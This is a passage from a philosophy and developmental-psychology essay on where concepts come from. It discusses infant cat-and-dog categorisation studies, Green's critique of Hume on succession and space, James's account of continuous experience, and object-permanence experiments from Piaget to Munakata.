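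When the other animal was a bird, the 16 infants who had seen cats spent 63.6% of their looking time on it, and the 16 who had seen dogs spent 61.7%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Other infants, who had not first been shown cats or dogs, had no preference for birds. A third set could tell individual cats and individual dogs apart, so the infants had probably not mistaken the new cat or dog for one they had already seen.

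Quinn and colleagues then paired a new cat with a new dog. Twelve infants who had seen cats looked at the dog 65.1% of the time, but twelve who had seen dogs looked at the cat only 50.2% of the time. The infants seemed to exclude dogs from their cat category but include cats in their dog category. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone did not establish the asymmetry. The researchers suspected that the dogs in their pictures varied too much. When they showed less varied dogs to two more groups of twelve, the infants looked at the new cat 63.4% and 65.1% of the time.

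French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, found a way to reverse the asymmetry. Members of the team had measured ten features of the original pictures, such as leg length and the distance between the eyes. Most of the cats' measurements fell within the dogs' range, but most of the dogs' measurements fell outside the cats' range. The team then chose cats that varied widely and dogs that closely resembled one another, and trained a small neural network to reproduce the ten measurements of each animal it received. A network trained on the new dogs reproduced the new cats badly, but one trained on the new cats did equally well with both animals. The researchers therefore predicted that infants would show the opposite asymmetry.

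Twelve infants who had seen the new dogs looked at a new cat 72.7% of the time, while twelve who had seen the new cats looked at a new dog 56.1% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. This time the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The pictures were still recognizable as cats and dogs, since ten adults sorted them with one mistake in total. But the infants grouped them differently when the spread of visible features changed. This makes it unlikely that they had a concept of cats before the experiment. They seem to have formed the category from the pictures.

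The result supports the kind of process the arithmetic above describes, but leaves the details open. The researchers chose the ten features, partly from what they knew about where infants look, and gave the network clean measurements that an infant would have to extract from a picture. Mermillod and colleagues (2013) argue that the original network is a better model of older infants than of three- and four-month-olds. The experiments also don't show that infants store an average. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that memories of individual examples could produce the effects that psychologists attribute to prototypes, an explanation that would fit Hume's view.

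Researchers later looked for the features that infants use. In eight experiments, Quinn and Eimas (1996), in *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*, found that information from the face and the outline of the head was both necessary and sufficient for infants to form a cat category that excluded dogs. *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) reports that infants could also tell the two animals apart by their silhouettes. Eimas, Quinn and Cowan (1994), in *Development of Exclusivity in Perceptually Based Categories of Young Infants*, found that the infants' category excluded dogs but, unlike an adult's, included female lions until the researchers changed how they familiarised the infants with cats.

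Locke expected children to begin with narrow ideas and move to broader ones. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* describes an experiment by Quinn and Johnson that suggests the opposite. Two-month-olds who had seen many cats showed no sign of a cat category that excluded other animals. But after seeing various mammals, infants of the same age treated a mammal they hadn't seen before as familiar and a piece of furniture as new. This doesn't show that they had abstracted the concept of a mammal by leaving out the differences between mammals, because they may have registered few of those differences.

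The test itself is also disputed. *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants* argues that a preference for something outside the category is not the strictest evidence of grouping. An infant might look longer at a dog just because it differs more from the cats she remembers. A stricter test would check whether she finds a new cat as familiar as one she has already seen. By that standard, the experiments with single animals count against a strong form of grouping, because infants who had seen one cat still looked longer at another. But after seeing only one cat, they had not yet had a chance to form a category.

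Infants don't always prefer what is new. *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization* cites an experiment in which infants of eight to ten months preferred new made-up words but familiar faces. An average score near 50% may therefore result from opposite preferences in different infants. In the 1993 experiment, the infants who had seen varied dogs had exceptionally scattered scores.

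### Whether infants' categories are concepts

Even if the infants did group the cats, this would show only that a new cat affects them much as the earlier cats did. A person who has a concept can also use it in new thoughts and inferences, and can misapply it. We cannot tell from the looking times in these experiments whether an infant can think that the cat is asleep, or that it is not a dog.

Evidence of something like inference comes later. *Eleven-Month-Olds Link Sound Properties With Animal Categories* describes earlier studies in which infants learned that animals of an unfamiliar kind made a certain sound. Eleven-month-olds expected the sound from new animals of that kind, but only after several examples, and nine-month-olds did not expect it at all. McDonough and Mandler, however, found that nine-month-olds could generalize properties from a single example. An infant who expects a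 sound from a new animal does more than find its appearance familiar, but a habit linking that appearance to the sound could produce the same expectation.

It is even harder to say when such an infant would be wrong. If a three-month-old's category consists only of whatever looks enough like the cat pictures she has seen, a lioness that she groups with the cats belongs in it, though an adult may call this a mistake. An older child can discover that a lioness is not a domestic cat and correct herself, because she takes the word "cat" to apply to a kind of animal and not to a look. Quinn and colleagues themselves say that infants' categories, which rest on surface features, differ in kind from adults' concepts. Wilfrid Sellars went further and argued that all awareness of kinds depends on language.

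The early categories may still help a child acquire the concept. If she already responds to most cats in the same way, she can work out what her parents mean by "cat" much more easily, because she doesn't have to try every possible way of grouping animals. She then has to learn that members of the group can share more than their appearance.

### Concepts that no similarity supplies

The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Mental Acts* (1957) that abstraction fails even as a general theory of adult concepts. His clearest examples are *not* and *or*. A child can look at a tomato and attend to its colour, but nothing in the tomato, or anywhere else in view, looks like *not*. When she thinks that a lime is not red, she sees only a green lime. Nor can she get *or* from an inner feeling of hesitation, because a ticket inspector who says that a ticket is valid on Monday or Tuesday isn't hesitating.

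In a similarity space, everything outside the cutoff around the red prototype forms a region that corresponds to *not red*, and a learner could come to respond to that region. But the concept *not* also applies to thoughts about weight, ownership or next Tuesday, and a lime that isn't red doesn't resemble a Tuesday that isn't a holiday in any way that would help her learn *not*. Similarly, *red or green* might correspond to two regions, but learning that pair would not teach anyone what *or* contributes to other thoughts. This doesn't settle whether infants have these concepts before they can talk.

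Geach raised a similar objection about number words. Two shoes and two knocks at a door have no look or sound in common. The same shoes count as two if someone counts shoes and as one if he counts pairs, though they look the same either way. So a child cannot get the concept *two* just by attending to a visible feature of the shoes.

Geach argues that abstraction cannot explain even the concept *coloured*, which it ought to handle easily. In Locke's procedure, someone compares red, green and blue things, ignores their particular colours, and keeps the fact that they are coloured. But a tomato's being coloured is not a separate feature from its redness, so if a person takes away the redness in thought, no colour remains for him to attend to. This is a strong objection to abstraction by selective attention or subtraction, but not to an account based on a similarity space, where the reds occupy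 a small region within the much larger region of all colours other than black, white and grey. A learner could respond to either region without finding a separate feature for each.

Abstraction may therefore explain how children come to group things by colour, shape or texture, and to recognise cats by sight. The learner must already respond to these features and give some differences more weight than others. A child may turn such groups into concepts if she can use them in thought and inference and can find out that she was wrong about them. Abstraction cannot explain *not*, *or* and the number words. It also cannot explain concepts such as *uncle* and *poison*, because uncles need not look alike and neither do poisons.

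It also doesn't explain the concept of similarity that Locke's first step seemed to depend on. If red and orange put a child into similar states, she may respond to them similarly without ever thinking that red is like orange, which is a thought about two colours and how they are related.

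## Combining separate feelings into the thought of a relation

Suppose someone knocks at a door and a dog barks. A listener may only hear the two sounds, or she may also think that the bark came after the knock, which is a thought about a relation between them. However long she attends to the pitch or loudness of either sound, she will not find *after* in it, so she will not get this concept by abstraction.

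Hume and the nineteenth-century psychologists who followed him relied on another process, association, in which separate feelings become linked through repetition and resemblance. They hoped to explain the ideas of time, space and cause this way.

### What association does with two sounds

Hume divided the contents of the mind into lively impressions and the fainter ideas that copy them. He thought that some impressions are simple and that all the others consist of simple ones, a view now known as psychological atomism. In vision, the atoms are coloured points with no size of their own. Klein (2009) explains in *On Hume on Space* that Hume supported this with an experiment in which someone puts a spot of ink on paper and walks backwards until it disappears. Hume argued that the impression of the spot just before it vanished must have been indivisible.

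On this theory, the knock produces an impression that fades into an idea, and the bark then produces another impression. If the dog barks at every caller, each new knock resembles the earlier ones, and by habit it brings to mind the idea of a bark before the dog barks. Hume traced the idea of cause to this habit. The listener has only the two sounds and a readiness to pass from one to the other, with no further impression of a power by which the knock produces the bark.

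But someone who expects a bark whenever she hears a knock need not be thinking about their order. Hume explained the idea of time separately, with the example of five notes played on a flute. The notes give us the idea of time, he wrote, but time is not a sixth impression that we hear. The mind just "takes notice of the manner" in which the notes appear. Likewise, someone who hears a knock and then a bark does not hear *after* as a third sound. So Hume's account of time depends on what this noticing is.

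### Green's argument about succession

The Oxford philosopher T. H. Green thought that Hume had no answer. Green was a founder of British idealism, the view that reality depends on thought. Klein (2007), in *The Rise of Empiricism*, describes how Green and his allies attacked the idea of a science of the mind. Because the psychologists of his day had built on Hume, Green began his attack with a long introduction (1874) to Hume's *Treatise*, reprinted in *Works of Thomas Hill Green*. In the introduction, he argued that the noticing fits none of the sources of ideas that Hume allowed. It isn't an impression of sense, because Hume denied that time is one. It can't be a compound of the five notes, because they never occur together. And Hume said that it isn't a new feeling that arises when we reflect on them.

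Hume more or less dismissed causal power as a fiction, but he could not do the same with time because, as Green pointed out, Hume's explanation of the idea of cause already requires people to be aware of one thing following another.

In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, which appeared in 1883 after his death, Green generalised the objection to cover any account on which a series of events produces the awareness of a series. Applied to the knock and the bark, the argument runs as follows:

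1. The sensation of the knock is over before the sensation of the bark begins.
2. To be aware that the bark came after the knock, the listener must have both sounds before her mind together and distinguish them.
3. Neither sensation is an awareness of both. Adding more sensations does not help, because each is only one more member of the series.
4. The series cannot produce this awareness as a later effect. An effect only follows events that are already over, but the awareness must be equally present to all of them.
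5. Events of which nobody is conscious cannot produce it either. Awareness does not consist of such events, and experience can never show that they regularly precede it, because they fall outside experience.
6. If there was consciousness of the events that produced it, that consciousness needs an explanation in its turn.
7. Therefore no series of events produces the awareness of succession, and a history that ends with this awareness must have assumed it.

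Green compared a mere succession of sensations to the changes a plant undergoes with the weather. The plant changes, but it isn't aware of changing. He made a similar point about surprise. A listener who has heard the dog bark after each of a hundred knocks may feel a jolt if it stays silent after a knock one morning. But she can discover that she was wrong only if she already took the sounds to form a series and the silence to be the next thing in it.

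The first three steps are convincing against Hume. Even if a faint idea of the knock lingers until the bark arrives, as his defenders might say, its faintness would not mark it as past, just as faintness did not mark the smell of the rose as past for Condillac's statue.

The fourth step depends on an ambiguity. Suppose that in bed that night, the listener thinks that the dog barked after the knock. Her thought is about both sounds, and in that sense both are present to it. But the thought occurs hours after either sound. Green needed the awareness to exist alongside each event, and thinking about past events doesn't require that.

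The fifth and sixth steps rest on a confusion between the person whose awareness needs explaining and the person who explains it. An anaesthetist can observe that patients regularly become aware of their surroundings after the drug has left their blood. She was conscious of this process and the patients were not, but her consciousness is not part of their history, so an explanation of how they woke up does not have to explain it.

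Green also relied on a general principle. According to the summary of Green's *Prolegomena to Ethics* by his editor, A. C. Bradley, self-consciousness could not develop from a merely natural beginning because there is no identity between the two. If this meant that a capacity can grow only out of an earlier version of itself, it is the assumption Baldwin rejected.

### A mechanism that responds to order

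What survives of Green's argument is a demand on the starting state. Two isolated feelings are not enough, because something has to keep the effect of the knock until the bark arrives and respond to the order in which they came. A simple device can do this. Let *K*(*t*) be 1 if the knock is sounding at time *t*, and 0 if it isn't, and let *B*(*t*) do the same for the bark. The device delays the signal from the knock by a fixed time *d* and multiplies it by the signal from the bark:

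*R*(*t*) = *K*(*t* − *d*) × *B*(*t*)

Suppose *d* is half a second. If the bark comes half a second after the knock, the two signals meet and the response *R* is 1. If the bark comes half a second before the knock, the delayed signal arrives one second after the bark, when *B* is 0, so there is no response.

No part of the device has the concept *after*, though its designer does. But the delay and the multiplication are neither sensations nor links formed by repetition, so a theorist who attributes something like them to an infant has to include them in the starting state or explain how they develop.

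The device responds to a knock followed by a bark, just as a pigeon responds to a red light. Unlike the listener, it can't use the order of these sounds to think about the order of anything else.

### Green's eternal consciousness and Knox's objection

Green drew a much larger conclusion, arguing in the *Prolegomena* that a sensation without any relations would not be a fact at all. Even the barest description of a feeling gives it a place in a sequence and some degree of strength, and both are relations. He also thought that relations exist only for a consciousness that holds the related things together.

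But the knock presumably comes before the bark even if everyone in the house is asleep. Green agreed that such facts do not depend on any particular person's thinking. He allowed that animals may feel without thinking, and that people feel without thinking for much of their lives. He concluded that a larger consciousness sustains all the relations in nature, and that it is not in time because it relates all events in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* describes this as a single corporate or divine consciousness of which individual minds are parts.

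This doesn't follow from the argument about succession. A listener has to hold the knock and the bark together to *think* that one followed the other, but that doesn't show that anyone has to do so for one to *have* followed the other. Someone who judges the order of two events must be distinct from both but doesn't have to be outside time, just as the official who decides which of two runners finished first can't be either runner but has to be at the track.

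Green still had to explain why babies seem to know so little. According to Bradley's summary, he thought that a person's consciousness grows to the extent that it depends on the body, while the knowledge itself belongs to an eternally complete consciousness that the body gradually allows to be realised. Green compared this to reading, where knowing that sentences have meanings helps us understand a particular sentence. But readers had to learn that written sentences have meanings, so the comparison assumes the kind of learning that needs explaining.

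In 1900, Howard Knox objected in the journal *Mind* that Green had made any psychology of thought impossible. If awareness of succession is not an event and no event can produce it, nothing that happens to a child can explain how she comes to have it.

Green would have accepted part of this, since he wanted to show that natural science cannot explain knowledge. He still left psychologists to trace how one way of thinking affects a later one, or which feelings regularly follow which. But people also differ in how well they notice order, and the same person notices it better at some times than at others. A tired listener may be unsure whether the knock or the bark came first. Green could attribute the difference to her body, but then her body explains why she hears the order on Monday and misses it on Tuesday. The eternal consciousness is the same on both days, so it explains neither her hearing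 the order nor her missing it.

### Green's case against Hume on space

Green's charge of circularity is clearest in his separate criticism of Hume's account of space. Hume wrote that he acquires the idea of extension by opening his eyes and seeing many bodies around him, then shutting his eyes and considering the distance between the bodies. Green objected that someone who considers the distance between things already has the idea of extension. He called the passage typical of histories of the mind that seem to explain a later state only because "the terms in which the earlier is described in effect assume the later".

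Green admitted that this might be just a careless sentence, and he turned to Hume's considered view. On this view, when Hume looks at a table, his senses give him only coloured points "disposed in a certain manner", and his idea of extension copies the points and their arrangement. But the arrangement isn't one of the points, and the points alone don't determine what someone sees. The same black and white points could make up a black globe beside a white cube, or a black cube beside a white globe.

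Hume tested suspicious ideas by asking which sense supplies them. Against the philosophers' idea of substance, he argued that "if it be perceiv'd by the eyes, it must be a colour". Green applied this test to the arrangement of the points, which is not a colour, a sound or a taste. By Hume's own standard, then, the idea of space is no better than the idea of substance.

Hume had tried to meet the difficulty by arguing that shape is not a separate idea and so needs no impression of its own. Someone who has seen only a white marble globe cannot separate its shape from its colour. But when he later sees a black globe and a white cube, he notices that the white globe resembles the first in shape and the second in colour. Klein reports that the Hume scholar Don Garrett thinks this argument solves the difficulty. Klein sides with Green, because a metaphysician could defend substance in the same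 way, by saying that a white globe, a yellow pyramid and a blue cube resemble one another in a respect in which none of them resembles injustice.

If Hume's answer is meant to explain how anyone comes to think about shape, it also faces Cassirer's objection, because the person must already be comparing the globes' shapes. A built-in response to shape would answer the objection, but such a response is more than a collection of coloured points.

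Green also argued that the parts of space exist together, while feelings come one after another. If each point is a feeling, the point at one edge of the table has gone before the point at the other edge arrives, so the points never form a table. A physiologist will reply that light strikes many parts of the retina at once. Green answered that the physiologist knows this about the eye, but a person who merely sees is not aware of it.

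This argument is weaker. Hume allowed that the colour, taste and smell of a fruit can be in the mind at the same time, and Green conceded that Hume never explicitly said that impressions of sight must be successive. Green inferred this from Hume's account of time and from a remark that impressions of touch "change every moment upon us". A follower of Hume could say that many coloured points appear at once, but would still have to explain how the viewer becomes aware of their arrangement.

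### James's evidence that sensation is continuous

In the late 1870s, William James belonged to a philosophical club in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that was reading Green's edition of Hume. Klein argues that James developed his theory of space partly in reply to Green and his admirers, beginning with his 1879 article "The Spatial Quale" (a quale is a felt quality). James thought Hume and Green were both wrong to assume that seeing or feeling an extended area means being aware of separate positions and of how they are related. They disagreed only about whether the senses or the intellect supplied the relations.

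If they were right, nobody could perceive an extended area without perceiving at least two positions in it. And anything that made the relations between positions harder to perceive should also make the area seem less extended. James described several observations that count against this:

- Stare at a distant point and slowly bring a hand into view from the side. The hand looks extended and seems to have parts before you can count the fingers. If you wiggle them, you see movement but still cannot tell one finger from another.
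- Turn your head upside down. Distances and directions in the scene become uncertain, but it looks as spread out as before.
- Find a place on the arm where two compass points an inch apart feel like one. A pencil line only a tenth of an inch long, drawn on the same spot, still produces a distinct feeling of movement and a vague sense of its direction.

James also reported an experiment on the perception of time by the Austrian physiologist Sigmund Exner. People who watched two electric sparks could no longer tell which came first when the interval between them fell to 0.045 seconds. When Exner placed the sparks so close together that their glow overlapped, viewers saw a single spark moving from one place to the other, and they continued to see this movement until the interval fell to 0.014 seconds. So people could see movement at intervals too short for them to tell the order of two separate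 flashes.

Klein discusses an objection that the philosopher Joan Weiner raised to the experiment on the arm. The skin may distinguish finer points when a pencil moves across it than when two compass points rest on it, in which case the feeling of movement could still consist of separate points. Klein replies that the atomists of James's time took the smallest points to have a fixed size, whether or not anything was moving. This reply protects James against Hume, though not against every possible atomist. The same objection could be raised against Exner's results, since he also changed the arrangement of the sparks between the two measurements.

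The observations are good evidence about what people are aware of, but weaker evidence about how that awareness arises. A mechanism like the one for the knock and the bark could detect movement by comparing signals from two neighbouring places on the skin, without the person being aware of either place. Her feeling of movement would be continuous, as James said, even though it depended on separate signals. This wouldn't help Hume, because he held that a sensation must be exactly what it appears to be.

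### Whether James answers Green

James replaced Hume's separate impressions with a continuous stream. He thought that every sensation has a vague quality of size or spread from the start, and that a person learns to pick out positions and relations later. For example, a swimmer in lukewarm water hardly feels any particular spot on her skin until someone pokes her with a stick. Interest also directs attention. Someone may miss a faint sail on the horizon until a friend points to it, and then go on seeing it after the friend has lowered his hand.

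James compared the mind to a sculptor who makes a statue by removing stone. He was answering the suspicion, which Klein finds throughout the tradition from Locke to Hume, that whatever the mind contributes must be a fiction. On James's theory, when the mind attends to a relation, it contributes by ignoring everything else, so it adds nothing that was not already there. James later recalled his relief at realising that the relations between places are themselves stretches of space. The gap between two trees, for example, is as much a part of what we see as the trees are.

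James treated time similarly. In the *Principles*, he agreed with Green that a succession of feelings is not a feeling of succession. But he held that the present we experience lasts for a short while and has an earlier and a later end. We hear thunder as breaking the silence before it, and our listener likewise hears the bark as following the knock. If so, nothing has to join the two sounds afterwards, because she never experienced them as isolated.

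This puts a felt relation in the starting state. Green could fairly say that James had conceded his main point against Hume, that no one can build awareness of succession out of feelings that lack it. But this makes James a nativist about that relation without making his account circular. He also doesn't need a consciousness outside time, since a feeling that lasts for a moment and includes an earlier and a later part is itself an event. Hume could not have made the same move so easily. Klein points out that Hume kept his list of what the senses supply very short to exclude ideas such as substance, an aim James did not share.

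The role James gave attention is harder to accept as it stands. If people pick an object out of the stream because it interests them, it isn't clear how it can interest them before they have picked it out. Klein suggests on James's behalf that people can vaguely recognise things they have not yet clearly distinguished, such as a hand at the edge of vision. An adult can do this because she knows what hands are, but a newborn doesn't, so the account needs something simpler for newborns, such as a tendency to look towards whatever moves or stands out from its background.

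Hearing the bark as following the knock is not enough to give a listener the concept *after*. Someone with that concept can think that Wednesday comes after Tuesday, or that the Romans reached Britain after the Celts, without having felt either succession. She can be wrong about which of two events came after the other. She can also infer that if the bark came after the knock, the knock did not come after the bark. James's stream of thought gives her an example of the relation to attend to, but it does not explain how she comes to apply the same concept to centuries.

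James did not offer a similar account of cause. According to Klein, he thought that concepts such as cause and substance arose by chance, not from sensation, and survived because they helped creatures find their way around. That would explain why people have kept the concept of cause, but not how anyone first came to think that the knock made the dog bark.

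## How infants come to represent objects

When a ball rolls under a sofa, a baby can no longer see or feel it, yet at some age she will go and look for it. She then understands that the ball exists while she isn't sensing it, which psychologists call object permanence. She can't get this concept by comparing examples, because nobody has a sensation of an unsensed ball. Psychologists have looked for its source in the baby's own actions, in an innate system for tracking objects, and in a process that analyses how things move.

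### Piaget's construction through action

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies build the concept of an object by acting. He assumed that they start with reflexes, such as sucking and grasping, and can repeat and modify them. He called a repeatable pattern of action a scheme. Fitting a new thing into an existing scheme is assimilation, as when a baby who often grasps a rattle grasps a spoon in much the same way. Changing a scheme to fit a new thing is accommodation, as when she learns to use both hands for a ball too large for her one-handed grasp. Schemes also combine, so a baby who once looked at some things and grasped others begins to grasp what she sees.

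Piaget divided the first two years of life, which he called the sensorimotor period, into six stages. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) summarises his account of how the concept of an object develops in each stage. For a young infant, Piaget wrote, a thing is "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes". He knew of behaviour that seemed to contradict this. In the first month, a baby may look away from something and then back at it. In the third stage, between four and nine months, she looks further along the path of a moving toy after losing sight of it, and stretches out her arm after a toy she has dropped.

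Piaget thought that the infant was only continuing an action that had brought her the toy before. His evidence was that she tries nothing else when the action fails. If someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, she does not lift the cloth, though she can lift cloths and grasp toys.

At about nine months, in the fourth stage, babies start to search for hidden objects. If a ball rolls behind a cushion and a baby can't reach it, she lifts the cushion, pulls it aside or gropes behind it. Piaget concluded that she now thinks of the ball as being behind the cushion, where any of several actions might reveal it.

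But between about nine and twelve months, a baby who has found a toy several times under one cloth and then watches someone hide it under another will often search under the first cloth again. Piaget took this to mean that she still connects the toy with what she did to find it. In the fifth stage, which begins at around a year, she searches where she last saw the toy go. In the sixth, from about eighteen months, she can also allow for movements she did not see.

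Explaining learning by assimilation and accommodation is not circular, because a baby can grasp a spoon as she grasped a rattle without thinking that both are graspable, just as the pigeon could peck at an orange light without thinking that it resembled a red one. It is harder to explain how coordinated actions could produce the thought of a lasting object. A baby who lifts a cushion and sees a ball learns that a ball appears when she lifts the cushion, but she would have the same experience if lifting the cushion created the ball.

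Piaget answered that several different actions lead to the same ball. But if the baby has to recognise it as the same ball, she already thinks of one thing that lasts from one action to the next. A defender could say that she merely expects a similar sight after lifting, pulling or groping. That removes the circularity, but her expectations are then all about what follows her own actions, and the defender must still explain how she comes to think of the ball as being there when she does nothing. Fodor objected more generally that no sequence of stages could give a child concepts more powerful than those she used to get through it.

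Some of Piaget's successors reject the assumption that learning has to begin with a set of innate representations, which *Emergent Constructivism* (2022) calls "foundationalism". On this view, nativists assume a rich set, often of concepts, and empiricists a sparse one, often of perceptions, so they differ only in degree. Allen and Bickhard (2013) likewise defend an account based on action as an alternative to both. In such accounts, representation emerges from interaction, including a newborn's interaction with the feelings of her own movement. These accounts still need a starting state, since something has to interact, but that state need not contain any representations. They then have to explain how interaction produces the first representation from things that represent nothing.

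### The screen that passed through a box

Other researchers confirmed most of what Piaget had observed but doubted his explanation. A baby has to move the cloth in order to reach a toy under it, and Piaget himself had found that babies only begin to combine actions in this way at about nine months. A younger baby might know where the toy is but be unable to organise the search.

Baillargeon and colleagues therefore designed a test that required only looking. They sat 21 infants, with an average age of five months and twelve days, in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. The screen swung 180 degrees, until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. The researchers repeated this until each infant's looking time had fallen by half, a procedure called habituation. They then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped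 at 120 degrees, where it would have touched the box, and came back down. In the other, it swung the full 180 degrees, as if nothing were in the way, and came back to reveal the box standing where it had been. The experimenters did this by using a one-way mirror to switch the infant's view, in mid-swing, to a second screen with no box behind it.

The infants had already grown tired of the full turn, yet they looked longer at it than at the shorter turn, which was new, by a margin that would very rarely arise by chance. If they had forgotten the box once it was out of view, they should have looked longer at the shorter turn. Another 22 infants watched the same movements with the box beside the screen's path instead of in it. They had no overall preference, although those who saw the full turn first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. So the box's position mattered, and the infants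 were not just more interested in a bigger swing.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants and a simpler trick, in which an assistant lowered the box through the floor while the screen hid it. Control groups saw the same movements without a box. At three and a half months, the infants as a group showed no preference. But Baillargeon noticed that some had habituated quickly, within six or seven trials, and others slowly or not at all. Only the quick ones looked longer at the impossible event. She then tested a new group, using a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box, and again only the quick habituators looked longer at the impossible event.

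| Infants | Behind the screen | Number | Seconds looking at full turn | Seconds looking at shorter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ months | Box | 12 | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months | Nothing | 12 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, quick to habituate | Box | 9 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, slow to habituate | Box | 11 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, quick to habituate | Toy | 12 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, slow to habituate | Toy | 12 | 23.2 | 26.4 |

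The groups were small and individual infants varied widely. Baillargeon also divided the first group of younger infants after seeing their results, which makes it easier to find a pattern by accident. The second group is better evidence because she used the same dividing line.

If Baillargeon's interpretation is right, Piaget was wrong about the process as well as the age. Infants of three and a half months do not yet reach properly for objects, let alone coordinate one action with another, so they cannot have acquired object permanence by coordinating actions. Baillargeon left open how they do acquire it. They might be born with the notion, or with a mechanism that learns it from a few observations. For example, babies who wave an arm in front of a toy will see their hand hide the toy and then uncover it.

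On this interpretation, the infants' state can also be wrong, a feature that the three-month-olds' cat categories seemed to lack. In the 1987 experiment the box was no longer behind the screen, so an infant who expected the screen to stop against the box was mistaken about where the box was.

### Rich and lean readings of looking times

*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* says that infants "understand" that hidden objects continue to exist. Marshall Haith thought that claims like this went too far. In a 1997 address to developmental psychologists, published as *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition* (Haith, 1998), he asked how much of the thinking was in the infant's head and how much in the theorist's. The experimenter knows that there is a box behind the screen and that solid things can't pass through each other, and may credit the infant with the same thoughts. James called this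 kind of mistake the psychologist's fallacy.

Looking times alone cannot rule this out. Bertenthal and Longo (2002) point out that looking times strictly show only that an infant can tell two displays apart. Any claim about why depends on how carefully the experimenter chose the displays. Haith suggested that a sensory trace of an object might persist after the object goes out of view. An infant in the screen experiment would then, in effect, still be seeing the box when the screen swept through it.

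Spelke (1998) replied in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* that adults' sensory traces in lighted rooms fade at least ten times too quickly for this explanation to work, and that nobody had found longer-lasting ones in infants. In the 1985 experiment, the trace would already have had to last about three seconds by the time the screen reached the box. A trace also could not explain experiments in which objects moved or changed while hidden.

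Her broader complaint was that Haith wanted researchers to eliminate every perceptual explanation before they considered a cognitive one. Spelke thought that both kinds of explanation need evidence, and that each should cover all the findings instead of one experiment at a time. She also rejected the argument that it is simpler to assume that infants know nothing. Every theory must end with the same adult, so a theory that assumes less knowledge at the start must assume a more powerful way of learning. That seems right, and it applies to every account of how concepts arise. But it doesn't justify using the word "understand". The screen results require only a state that the box causes, that persists once the box is out of sight, that carries information about its position, and that affects how the infant responds to the screen, not the thought that two solid things can't occupy the same space.

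Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered an even simpler explanation. An infant who has not yet taken in an event may prefer to see more of it. In the original experiments every infant had first watched the full turn, so the impossible event also had the familiar movement. Infants may have looked at it longer because they were still taking in that movement, not because they were surprised.

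To separate the two, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to different events. Some saw the screen make a full turn with no block, some saw it stop at a block, and some saw it make a full turn that seemed to pass through a block. All the infants then saw these three events and a shorter turn with no block. If impossibility attracts infants, they should look longer at the screen passing through the block, even after allowing for what each had seen before. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that preferences for the new and the familiar determined how long the infants looked. In the same year, Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen also argued, from experiments with eight-month-olds, that familiarity and novelty could explain how infants respond to the screen.

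A simple preference for the familiar movement does not fit the control groups, because those infants had also habituated to the full turn but did not look longer at it when the box was absent or out of the way. A defender of the familiarity explanation can say that a new box in the screen's path gives infants more to take in and so revives their interest in the movement they know. The three-month-olds' results count against this reply. The infants who were slow to habituate should have had the most left to take in about the full turn, yet they did not prefer it. But the quick infants may have seen too little of the movement. In the first of the two younger groups, they had watched the screen for an average of 181 seconds before the test, compared with 255 for the slow ones.

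The screen experiment alone can't settle the matter. Other experiments used different events, and some measured reaching. Infants well under nine months will reach for a toy after the lights go out, although Baillargeon and colleagues noted that they might just be finishing a movement they began in the light. Defenders of early knowledge have also acknowledged challenges to other evidence. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, described new data from Cohen and Kathryn Marks as a strong challenge to a well-known experiment on infant arithmetic, and said that the data applied equally to an explanation she had helped develop, in which infants keep track of individual objects.

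### Why a baby who expects the box does not look for the toy

If five-month-olds represent hidden objects, they should search for them as soon as searching is easy enough. Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested this in 1997. According to Spelke, they trained infants to get a toy by pulling a blanket or pressing a button, then placed a transparent or an opaque cover in front of the toy or an empty stage. With the transparent cover, infants pulled or pressed more often when there was a toy. With the opaque cover, the toy's presence made no difference. Both covers required the same action, so a lack of skill alone cannot explain why infants failed with the opaque one.

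In *The Effects of Graded Occlusion on Manual Search and Visual Attention*, Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) placed objects behind transparent, semitransparent and opaque curtains. How much infants of five to eight months searched depended on how well the curtain hid the object. An inability to move curtains can't alone explain this result, because it should have affected search equally with all three.

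So infants fail to search at least partly because of how they represent the hidden toy. But the toy need not have ceased to exist for them, as Piaget believed it had. Munakata and colleagues proposed that representations vary in strength, and that different behaviours require different strengths. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a toy in full view produces a representation of strength 1, that a baby looks longer at an impossible event if her representation of a hidden object is above 0.3, and that she searches only if it is above 0.6.

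| Age | Strength for a hidden toy | Looks longer | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | No | No |
| 5 months | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| 7 months | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 9 months | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The strength rises by the same amount every two months, but searching seems to appear all at once. Someone who watched only the baby's hands would conclude that she had acquired a new concept between seven and nine months.

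Munakata added that representations compete, so the sight of a cover weakens the representation of whatever is behind it. She therefore predicted that a baby would find it easier to reach for a hidden object if the room also went dark. She tested six-month-olds with a moving object that disappeared for a moment before it came within reach, because it passed behind a screen, the lights went out, or both. The infants seldom reached in any condition. But they reached more often in the dark than when a screen hid the object in the light, and adding a screen in the dark made no difference.

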